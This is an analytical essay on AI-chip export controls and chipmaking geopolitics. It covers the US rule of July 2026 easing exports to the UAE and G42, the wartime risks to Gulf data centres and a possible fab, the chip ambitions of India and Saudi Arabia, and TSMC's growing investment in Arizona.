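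AI chips gave Washington more leverage, because no other company made chips as good as Nvidia's. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to a wide group of countries. The group included the Emirates because they were in Country Group D:4, BIS's list of countries that raise missile-technology concerns.

G42, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2018 as its national AI champion, was the company with the most to lose. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had used Huawei equipment, worked with Chinese companies on Covid testing and vaccine trials, and invested in Chinese technology firms.

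American intelligence feared that technology sold to G42 would end up in China. The CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*. American officials were also looking into the earlier work of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, at DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that investigators linked to surveillance. Gannon's assignment became a back channel between the two governments. After American officials passed on their concerns, G42 removed Huawei equipment and tightened its compliance procedures.

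Xiao said publicly in December 2023 that G42 could not work with both sides. By February 2024 the company had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

Unlike the F-35 buyers two years earlier, G42 had no alternative supplier, so it gave way. But the Emirati state kept its ties with China. In August 2023, while G42 was under scrutiny, the Emirati and Chinese air forces held their first joint exercise, in Xinjiang. In January 2024 the Emirates joined BRICS, a group of emerging economies of which China is the largest. These ties matter because a fab in the Emirates would depend on the state at least as much as on any one company.

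It is also unclear how complete G42's break was. Politico later reported that in 2025 staff at the Commerce Department warned against easing controls on the Emirates, partly because of G42's links with Huawei. Two summaries of that report differ on these links. Mail.ru's *Politico*, in Russian, describes G42 as still using Huawei equipment and services, while Kayhan's *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE’s Role in Terrorist War on Iran*, from an Iranian newspaper hostile to the deal, refers to an earlier dependence. If G42 still used Huawei in 2025, it had not kept its side of the bargain.

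In its first months, the second Trump administration reached the May 2025 agreement, which set the preliminary quota of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The agreement provided for a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first stage of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion and to match their AI projects at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Core42, G42's cloud computing subsidiary, is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

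Chips were slow to arrive under the agreement. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, a critical essay, describes late export licences and negotiations that stalled over security requirements and investment commitments. Even under a friendly administration, approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 chips took six months.

### The war and the rule of 10 July 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, in a campaign the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Kayhan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati aircraft struck Iranian energy infrastructure dozens of times in the opening days, before Iran had retaliated against anyone. The reported timing suits Tehran's version of events, so it deserves some caution. The Emirates' support for the campaign is not in doubt, because the American government cited it as a reason for what followed.

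On 10 July BIS upgraded the Emirates' export status. The BIS press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions the country's support for Epic Fury, its status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and its commitment to prevent diversion. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) connects the change to the Emirates' growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status (Semafor, *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, 2026).

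The rule itself, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, works in several steps.

First, BIS took the Emirates out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, its lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions for items controlled for those reasons. Before July, for example, an American company needed a licence to show a drone subject to missile controls at an Emirati trade fair. BIS also dropped the special restrictions on helping Emirati missile and drone programmes.

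Second, BIS added the Emirates to Country Group A:5, the group for close partners. The placement is unusual because the country belongs to none of the four international export-control regimes, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). Countries in A:5 normally qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a broad exception that covers many military and dual-use goods. BIS limited STA in the Emirates to recipients that it approves by name.

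Third, BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS currently enforces that requirement mainly for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so taking the Emirates out of D:4 would otherwise have removed it for every buyer in the country. For the less powerful class of controlled chips, BIS therefore named the Emirates in the regulation. For the most powerful class, it relies on a worldwide requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it has stopped enforcing in most of the world but never formally repealed, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The control on the most powerful chips therefore has the weaker legal basis, and it would disappear if BIS repealed the Biden rule without replacing that provision.

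Fourth, BIS created a list of approved recipients, who no longer need a licence for each shipment:

| Recipient in the Emirates | AI chips without a licence | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
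| MGX | No, but BIS will "favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The list sets no limit on quantity, so the listed buyers can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell them. The rule omits the yearly quota of May 2025. The permission would also matter for a fab, because if dies made in Abu Dhabi were packaged into accelerators in Taiwan, G42 could bring the finished products back without a licence as long as its approval lasted.

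Exporters still need a licence to ship chips to a buyer operating in the Emirates if that buyer is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent company. Covington explains that they also need one if they know the chips will train AI models for Chinese parties for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Much ordinary commercial work for Chinese customers therefore falls outside this second control.

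Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally helps review export licences, is not part of that procedure. BIS has not specified what information an applicant must provide, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

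The promise to MGX is even less formal. It is a single sentence in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a licence for every transaction, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The sentence covers "semiconductors and servers" but not the machines that make semiconductors, so it would not help MGX, which took part in the 2025 talks with TSMC, to equip a plant.

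### Could G42 become an American company?

According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. BIS did not define the phrase. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. Becoming a U.S. company could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board.

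The legal text is stricter than the introduction. A note to the list ends both approvals automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice, and it does not mention becoming American. On a strict reading, G42 could move its headquarters to Delaware and still lose its access if BIS did nothing. Covington and other firms read the two passages together and treat becoming American as enough to keep access. BIS presumably intends that, but the uncertainty gives it more bargaining power.

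G42 plans to become an American company, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. In a statement to EnterpriseAM, the company stressed that it already has American shareholders and partners and would comply with all requirements. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its access to the chips without restructuring. She thinks the ambiguity will last as long as Washington sees commercial benefit and no evidence of risk.

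BIS gave G42 access for 270 days and can let that access lapse without taking anything back. BIS could put a similar condition on the Emirati shareholders in a fab, but replacing them with shareholders of another nationality would not change who polices the site.

### Does the rule make it easier to equip a fab?

BIS refers to chip manufacturing once in the July rule, where it lists "certain advanced dual-use items usable in semiconductor packaging" among the goods that approved recipients can now get through STA. The press release omits packaging, but *BIS Eases Controls on Exports to UAE*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, includes it. Neither the rule nor the law firms' notes mention wafer-fabrication tools.

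The Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods, shows whether those tools became easier to export. Its entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B001, places the machines under three kinds of control, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Most of the machines that an advanced fab needs require a licence on grounds of destination only when they go to Macau or to a D:5 country such as China, according to the eCFR's *Regional stability*. These machines include EUV scanners, the best of the older deep-ultraviolet scanners, and many tools that deposit or etch thin layers. The Emirates were never in D:5, so BIS had no destination-based licence requirement to remove for these machines.

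Two kinds of dry-etching machine, and the masks used in EUV lithography, need a licence for export anywhere in the world. One of the etchers removes silicon-germanium while leaving the silicon next to it almost untouched, a step in building the gate-all-around transistors that TSMC introduced at 2 nanometres. Exporters cannot use STA for these items even in A:5 countries, so the Emirates' promotion made no difference here either.

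The remaining items are under an older national-security control. The Emirates could already receive some of them, such as certain ion implanters, through an exception for Country Group B. STA now adds a few more, including machines that write masks, but the only approved recipients are government agencies and eight American technology companies, none of which is likely to run a wafer fab in Abu Dhabi.

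The rule eases exports of some packaging items and a few specialised tools to a short list of buyers, but does not change the controls on the main fab tools. TSMC is not on the list. Neither is Mubadala, which the government's approval does not cover because it is state-owned. Either could apply, and a favourable answer would take at most 35 days. That is a fairly low barrier for packaging, which currently has to be done in Asia for dies from any Gulf fab.

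American export law was also a weaker obstacle to a fab before July than the debate in 2025 suggested. Washington could still stop one by refusing a licence for the two kinds of etcher, asking the Dutch government to withhold EUV machines, or writing a new rule. The worldwide control on EUV masks might be its most useful tool in the long run. If American jurisdiction covers masks made in Taiwan, which depends on the foreign direct product rule, BIS could keep new designs out of the plant without shutting down production of the old ones. That would be much closer to withholding chips in instalments than the all-or-nothing threat of pulling out engineers is.

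The regulations are less strict about people. The licence requirement for the newest tools also covers some of the technology for using them, but it exempts deemed exports, the sharing of technology with foreign nationals. Unless another control applied, a plant in Abu Dhabi could teach that technology to a Chinese engineer without a licence. BIS has been stricter about gate-all-around processes, which an employer generally needs a licence to teach to a Chinese citizen but not to an Emirati. A plant that opened in the early 2030s might run such a process even under Taiwan's N-2 rule. The stricter provision would not cover a plant running at 3 or 4 nanometres.

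### Leakage, crypto and the critics

The Commerce Department's own staff made much of the case against the upgrade. In 2025 memos reported by Politico, they described the Emirates as "the primary diversion point for sensitive U.S. technologies" in the region. They warned that outsiders could get into G42's unsecured systems and that several of G42's Emirati partners employed executives who had worked for Chinese technology firms or invested in them. Senior officials, including Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, went ahead anyway. A former employee told Politico that the outcome had seemed decided in advance.

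BIS takes the opposite view in the rule. It calls the Emirates a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and says its export control officer there works with the local authorities against smuggling networks. It does not respond to the specific warnings about G42. The staff's claims are more detailed, but some prove little. A manager who once worked for a Chinese company has not necessarily passed anything to it. Diversion through the Emirates often involves small trading companies in a very large port, and a fab run by TSMC would be easier to watch than hundreds of them. The evidence about G42's systems is more worrying because it concerns the company that received the chips.

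The Bulwark's essay argues that the administration has given up the security conditions it once promised. It warns that if leading AI models run on Emirati soil, their weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, will be easier to steal. The essay is right that case-by-case licensing has ended, but it overstates the change when it claims that all restrictions on sales to the Emirati government and G42 have gone, since the controls on Chinese users and military uses remain.

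Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, also think it is unclear what Washington got in return. The official answer is military support and money. The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and BIS reports that they have "reaffirmed" their commitment to match their own AI build-out with investment in America. The investment promises date from 2025, so only the wartime military support is new.

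A less flattering possible explanation is the Trump family's business ties to the Emirates. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. Kayhan reports that $187 million of this went to Trump-linked entities and that two senior G42 executives joined World Liberty's board. Steve Witkoff, who met TSMC about the fab as Trump's envoy, co-owns World Liberty.

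MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty and meant to stay worth one dollar, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of such a token can invest the dollars that back it and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision corrupt and asked for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify.

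The White House has denied any conflict of interest, on the grounds that Trump's children manage his assets. When the World Liberty stake came to light in early 2026, Trump said he had not known about it. The Emirati side points to its record as a partner and its investments in the United States. No published evidence shows that officials traded chips for the investment. The Biden administration had already been negotiating chip access with the Emirates, and the war gave Washington an obvious reason to reward them. But the suspicion matters for a fab even if it is unfounded, because a future administration that thought the deal was corrupt would have a strong motive to undo it.

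For TSMC, US policy has been as hard to predict as Emirati policy. In the five and a half years between the signing of the F-35 deal and the July rule, the United States held back the jets, required licences for AI chip exports to the Emirates, agreed to sell them half a million chips a year, and then removed the limit for chosen buyers. A fab begun in January 2021 would have started production partway through these changes.

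### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war improved the Emirates' standing in Washington but also made them a target. In March 2026 Iranian strikes hit two facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, in the Emirates, and smoke rose over Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, after another strike. The Bulwark reports that Iran also bombed an Amazon site in Bahrain and threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the Abu Dhabi campus.

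AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres with their own power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone does not affect the others. The strikes damaged two of its Emirati zones at once. The Bulwark reported in the summer that Amazon's Middle East servers were still offline. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data and computing resources that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones.

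Even so, customers who had copied their data to another country could carry on, because a cloud company with the data and spare machines can restart a program in Frankfurt or Mumbai within minutes. Half-finished wafers can't be copied to another plant. Production takes around three months, so a plant that starts 20,000 wafers a month has about 60,000 in progress at any time. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 per wafer, they would sell for about $1.2 billion once finished. A strike that cut the power or let dust into the clean rooms could ruin many of them even if it damaged no machines.

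In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, and the company needed more than a month to get back to normal even though the building was intact. Damage from a missile strike would take far longer to repair, because replacement machines come from a few suppliers with long backlogs. Customers could not easily move their orders elsewhere, because each chip design is tuned to a particular process and TSMC has already sold the capacity of its other advanced fabs.

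The owner of a damaged fab would also bear the cost for longer than a cloud company does after losing a data centre. Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators every year or two, so the data centre's equipment would soon have been out of date anyway, whereas a fab takes years to pay for itself. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, and the Bulwark reports that insurance costs in the Gulf rose sharply after the fighting began. Abu Dhabi could guarantee TSMC against losses, but that would compensate its shareholders without producing any chips for its customers.

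### Supplies in wartime

Even an undamaged fab can stop if its deliveries fail or its staff leave. The war drove foreign workers out of the Gulf and disrupted Gulf ports. Most sea freight to Abu Dhabi and Dubai passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which runs along the Iranian coast. The Emirates also have ports outside the strait, at Fujairah and Khor Fakkan, and trucks can carry goods across the country from there. Air freight is practical for finished wafers, which are light and valuable, but less so for large volumes of dangerous chemicals.

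Losing foreign workers would do more damage. If the fab's engineers and the suppliers' technicians left during a war, the plant would lose the same people Washington might withdraw in a political dispute, but in this case Washington would want the plant to keep running.

The war also affected fabs thousands of miles away. Qatar, the Emirates' neighbour, normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and ships it out through Hormuz. TSMC, which had stocks and other suppliers, kept producing. An Emirati fab could plausibly have brought in helium overland from Qatar, but it would still have needed chemicals, resists and spare parts from Asia, Europe and the United States.

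### Why the Gulf might still be a sound site

The strikes have not ended the building boom. The first part of the 5-gigawatt campus should still open before the end of 2026, and BIS gave the eight American companies their licence-free status more than four months after the war began. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf was "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty", and he argues that it will gain autonomy over time through close ties with America. Yasir Atalan of CSIS thinks the Gulf states will have to treat their AI infrastructure as one shared regional project, which could make it easier to back up one country's systems in another.

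These arguments are stronger for data centres than for a fab. The companies that kept building in the Emirates can spread their work over several countries, and they want cheap energy and land, which the war did not take away. Their decision to stay is evidence that the region is still worth investing in, but it is weaker evidence for building a fab there, because a fab cannot be duplicated.

Israel provides a better comparison. Intel has made chips at Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, since the 1990s, and kept the plant running through repeated wars and missile attacks. The plant has excellent air defences, and a plant in Abu Dhabi would have good but weaker ones. But Intel also had a large workforce of Israeli engineers, who had reason to stay during the attacks. Abu Dhabi would need many years to build a similar workforce.

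TSMC might still reasonably accept some risk in the Gulf as a hedge against a larger one at home, but it does not need to decide now. In November EnterpriseAM still described the war as ongoing, and by April 2027 the company will know whether Washington has let G42 keep its chips. The plant could not reach full production before 2030 in any case, so waiting those few months would do little harm.

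## India and Saudi Arabia as would-be hosts

Like the Emirates, India and Saudi Arabia want to make chips, and each has close ties to a rival of the United States. Neither has an advanced fab or an agreement to build one. India is building a fab for older kinds of chips. Saudi Arabia is buying thousands of AI chips but has only talked about making them.

### The Dholera fab

India's first large silicon fab is under construction at Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat. Tata Electronics, part of India's biggest conglomerate, owns it, and Powerchip (PSMC), a Taiwanese foundry much smaller than TSMC, provides the technology. The plant will cost about $11 billion and be able to make 50,000 wafers a month. Its most advanced node will be 28 nanometres, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*. The leading AI accelerators use 5 nanometres or less, so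 Dholera will not be able to make them.

*Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Tata's Indian plant would begin production with a decades-old 90-nanometre process, so 28-nanometre chips may have to wait. By September the plan was to start with 90, 55 and 28 nanometres, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (2026). Tata once aimed to start by the end of 2026, but the machines will only begin to arrive in 2027 and the minister in charge now expects commercial operations in mid-2028, according to Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab*.

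Tata's own figures show why its plant needs government help. The company expects running costs of about $500 million a year, or roughly $830 a wafer if the plant is full. Writing off $11 billion over ten years would add about $1,830, bringing the total to nearly $2,700. CSET estimated in 2020 that a 28-nanometre wafer sold for about $2,900 and a 90-nanometre wafer for about $1,650. Without subsidies, the plant would barely cover its costs at 28 nanometres and would lose about $1,000 on every wafer at 90. India's central government pays half the cost of approved fabs, and Gujarat adds about a fifth. Together, these subsidies cut the write-off to about $550 a wafer, which leaves a small margin even at 90 nanometres if the plant stays full.

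India's arrangement with Powerchip resembles Taiwan's with RCA in 1976, in that India is licensing a process and sending people abroad to learn it. About 300 Indian graduates are training at Powerchip's fab in Taiwan, and Tata has hired experts from 14 or 15 countries. Tata needs more than 5,000 engineers and technicians for Dholera and a packaging plant in Assam, and its supply chain chief, Srinivas Sathya, sees "quite a chasm" between India's graduates and what the industry needs. But Tata will own the site and the experience will stay with an Indian company, which gives India much more control than it would have over a TSMC plant. In return, India has to accept an old node, because no leading foundry licenses its newest processes to an outsider on such terms.

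### India's plans for advanced nodes

In July 2026 the Indian cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme, worth 1.275 trillion rupees (about $14 billion). It will run for six years and subsidise suppliers of chemicals and gases as well as chipmakers, according to The Indian Express' *Cabinet approves Semiconductor Mission 2.0 with Rs 1.27 lakh crore outlay*. The government wants India to be able to design and make the chips for 70–75% of domestic applications by 2029. This target is less ambitious than it sounds, since most chips in cars, appliances and power systems use mature nodes.

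The plans also include a roadmap to 3 and 2 nanometres, but no company has agreed to build a fab at either node. The official outline places nodes beyond 28 nanometres under research with Indian and foreign centres, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre fab costs $28 billion. If the government paid half of that for a single plant, it would use up the programme's whole budget.

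Hsiao reported in May 2025, citing supply-chain sources, that India, Singapore and Qatar had all lobbied TSMC for fabs and been turned down. The company gave no reasons. *TSMC Declines India's Factory Proposal as Nation Launches 3nm Chip Design Centers* (Abhishek, 2025) cites analysts who blame the lack of a mature supply chain. That may be true of India and Qatar, but it doesn't explain the refusal to Singapore, which has made chips for decades and where TSMC already co-owns a fab.

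Wei gave a better explanation at TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June 2025, where, the Tribune reports, he promised to give priority to places near the company's largest clients. Asked about the Emirates, he answered, "Two words: we won't." India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have no chip designer on the scale of Nvidia or Apple.

India comes closest to having customers for an advanced chip plant. It is the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones by volume, according to Singh in *Cabinet clears ₹1.28 trn ISM 2.0, approves ₹62,500 cr for mobile scheme*. But Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, rather than the companies that assemble the phones, order the processors from foundries, and processors are so light that flying them in costs almost nothing. India's first chip programme produced more than 105 chip-design start-ups, but none of them yet buys advanced wafers in large quantities.

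Demand for older chips is real. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says customers have already booked much of the Dholera plant's capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *'India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028'* (2026). The Dutch company Nexperia plans to have power transistors made there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026). India distrusts China, but this customer's parent company, Wingtech, is Chinese, although a Dutch court suspended its control of Nexperia in October 2025.

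### Russia, China and Washington

Compared with the Emirates, India presents almost the opposite problem. Its rival is China, and its old friend is Russia.

Indian and Chinese troops fought on their Himalayan border in June 2020, and 20 Indian soldiers died. India tightened its rules on Chinese investment that year, banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and later kept Huawei out of its 5G trials. American officials had to talk G42 out of using Huawei, but they would not need to do the same with India. Relations between India and China have improved since they agreed on border patrols in October 2024, but an Indian government would still have strong reasons of its own to keep a fab's secrets from Beijing.

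Russia supplied about 72% of India's arms imports in 2010–14 and still supplied 36% in 2020–24. In October 2018 India agreed to buy Russia's S-400 air defence system for more than $5 billion. The United States imposed sanctions on Turkey for buying the same system, but not on India. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, India became one of the biggest buyers of Russian oil, and Russia's share of India's crude imports rose from about 2% to more than a third.

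These ties could affect who gets the chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai drug company had exported about $300 million of advanced Dell servers to Russia within a few months, some of them with AI processors from Nvidia or AMD. Diversion like this doesn't require a fab. Dholera's chips would be useless for training AI models, but missiles and drones use many older chips, and Russia has trouble making its own. In the near term, the main concern in India is therefore simple chips leaking to Russia, since China can already make chips like Dholera's in large quantities.

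The United States has punished India for its ties to Russia without restricting its access to technology. In August 2025 the Trump administration imposed an extra 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, bringing the total to 50% for many products. The extra tariff exempted phones and semiconductors, and BIS did not change India's export status. That October, while the tariff was still in force, the two governments signed the US Department of Defense's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025), agreeing to hold more joint exercises and cooperate more closely on logistics. The administration dropped the oil tariff in February 2026 as part of a trade deal. This is fairly encouraging for a fab owner, because the two governments kept their dispute separate from the rules on chips and tools.

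### The precedent that Emirati officials cited

When Emirati officials asked the White House for better export treatment after the war with Iran began, they pointed to what India had gained from becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Jerusalem Post.

The designation itself changed no export rule. The changes came in steps:

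1. In June 2016 the two governments announced the new status, and India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, one of the four international groups whose members coordinate their export controls.
2. In January 2017 BIS adopted a policy of generally approving licences for goods that it controlled only for national security or regional stability reasons, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2017) explains. Exporters still had to apply.
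3. India joined two more of the groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.
4. In August 2018 BIS moved India into Country Group A:5 as its 37th member. The rule in the Federal Register (2018) gives two grounds, India's defence status and its membership of three of the four groups. (China has blocked its entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group.)

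The precedent only partly supports the Emirati case. The Emirates could point to the same defence status and to their help in a war, but they belong to none of the four groups. Membership matters because it commits a country to controlling its own exports. BIS made up for this by limiting the Strategic Trade Authorization exception to named recipients in the Emirates, whereas exporters to India can use it for any buyer who meets its ordinary conditions.

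India's A:5 status also covers AI chips, because countries in that group are normally exempt from the licence requirement that BIS now enforces, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains. An Indian company with no Chinese parent can therefore buy Nvidia's best processors without an American licence, so India doesn't need a fab to get computing power.

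That access was less secure than it looked. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. It put India in the middle tier with about 150 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. India had been in A:5 for six and a half years but was still not grouped with the closest allies. The tiers never took effect, but for a few months an investor in India would have had to plan for limits on chips.

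### Saudi Arabia's money and Chinese partners

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Alat in February 2024 to invest $100 billion in manufacturing by 2030. That sum covers semiconductors but also other products, including robots and heavy machinery, and Alat has not announced an advanced fab. The kingdom's separate National Semiconductor Hub aims to attract 50 chip-design companies by 2030, mostly to design fairly simple chips.

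Humain, a Saudi company founded in May 2025, builds data centres. The Public Investment Fund owns 51% of it, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned the rest since November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, more than ten times the 290.5 megawatts of data centres in the whole kingdom in September 2026. In October 2026 it agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 processors, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Most of that capacity depends on final agreements, and 50 megawatts of it will serve an unnamed American customer.

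Saudi Arabia came closest to foundry talks in September 2026, when its communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, met Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, in California. They discussed "activating" the role of Intel Foundry, Intel's contract chipmaking business, in the kingdom, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية توسع شراكات الذكاء الاصطناعي وأشباه الموصلات* (2026). That could mean building a plant, but it could as easily mean ordering chips from Intel's existing fabs. The two sides announced no site, node or budget. The American government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, so it would have a say in any Intel plant in Saudi Arabia as a shareholder as well as a regulator.

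Saudi Arabia's links to China are at least as visible as the Emirates'. Alat partnered with Dahua, a surveillance company that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2019, and agreed to invest $2 billion in the computer maker Lenovo. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and an Aramco venture fund invested in the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. That year Alat's chief executive, Amit Midha, told Bloomberg that the company would pull out of China if the United States asked it to. G42 made a similar choice under pressure, but Alat's statement was only a promise.

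Washington has been more cautious with Riyadh than with Abu Dhabi. Humain received the same chip approval as G42 in November 2025, as Soliman notes, and Trump named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally that month. But Saudi Arabia did not receive the July 2026 upgrade, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, and advanced AI chips for Humain still need American licences. Leber and colleagues expect the Saudis to ask for the same treatment and doubt that Washington can keep favouring one Gulf state over another.

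Saudi Arabia is no safer than its neighbour. In October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, and the organisers of the country's biggest investment conference postponed it to 2027.

### What keeps the leading foundries away

| | Emirates | India | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Mostly foreign | Many graduates, few with fab experience | More local graduates than the Emirates, few with fab experience |
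| Money | More than $100 billion discussed in 2024 | About $14 billion for the whole second programme | Large state fund with many other projects |
| Power | 5-gigawatt AI campus planned | Two grid connections promised at Dholera | Cheap energy, 3 gigawatts of data centres planned |
| Customers | Buyers of finished accelerators | Buyers of older chips | Buyers of finished accelerators |
| Rival ties | China | Russia | China |
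| AI chips | Licence-free for listed buyers | Licence-free for most buyers | Licence needed |

The workforce row relies partly on a report cited by Leber and colleagues, which estimates that more than half of Saudi Arabia's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with about 15% in the Emirates. The figures cover AI specialists rather than process engineers, but they give some idea of how many skilled people might stay in a war.

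Economics explains TSMC's refusal to build in India better than security does, since India has had favoured export status since 2018 and regards China as a threat. The economic explanation is stronger still for Singapore, which has an established chip industry and where few people in Washington would object to a fab on security grounds. The evidence for both refusals is second-hand, and TSMC might prefer to keep any political reasons to itself. But unlike security concerns, a shortage of large customers explains all the refusals.

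Security policy has hardly been tested in Saudi Arabia, where no foundry is publicly known to have tried to bring in advanced fab tools. As in the Emirates, a foundry could import most of these tools without an American licence, though Washington could write a new rule if one tried.

The Emirates got further than either country because they offered to pay for the plant, and the talks then depended on Washington's view of the security risks. If India funded its programme more generously, or Saudi Arabia made Intel a firm offer, their talks would probably also depend on Washington's view of the risks. India would then have to address concerns about its ties to Russia, and Saudi Arabia about its ties to Huawei and Dahua.

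Politics also affects the economics by drawing foundries elsewhere. Abhishek attributes TSMC's expansion in the United States, Japan and Germany partly to political pressure. Those plants compete for the experienced engineers that a fab in Gujarat or near Riyadh would need.

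## Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden: plants in allied countries

TSMC has put most of its new foreign plants in the United States, Japan and Germany. Hardly anyone fears that these allied governments will pass chips or secrets to Beijing. The strongest objections come from Taiwan, where many people think every advanced plant abroad gives other countries less reason to defend the island. No treaty obliges any of the three host countries to defend Taiwan.

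### How the Arizona pledge grew

In May 2020 TSMC announced a single fab in Phoenix. It has since raised its pledge four times, twice under Joe Biden and twice under Donald Trump.

| Date | Total pledge | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab for 5-nanometre chips |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs, for 4 and 3 nanometres |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
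| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 12 fabs and packaging plants, and a research centre |

When Trump broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, he put TSMC's total investment in Arizona at $365 billion, while TSMC put it at $265 billion. Wei had told the audience that he was there to announce "another $100 billion", and Trump took this as new money. Trump also corrected his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had used the lower figure, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the July pledge. The White House stood by Trump's number, according to 24 Chasa's *Инвестициите на TSMC в Аризона ще са 265 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report.

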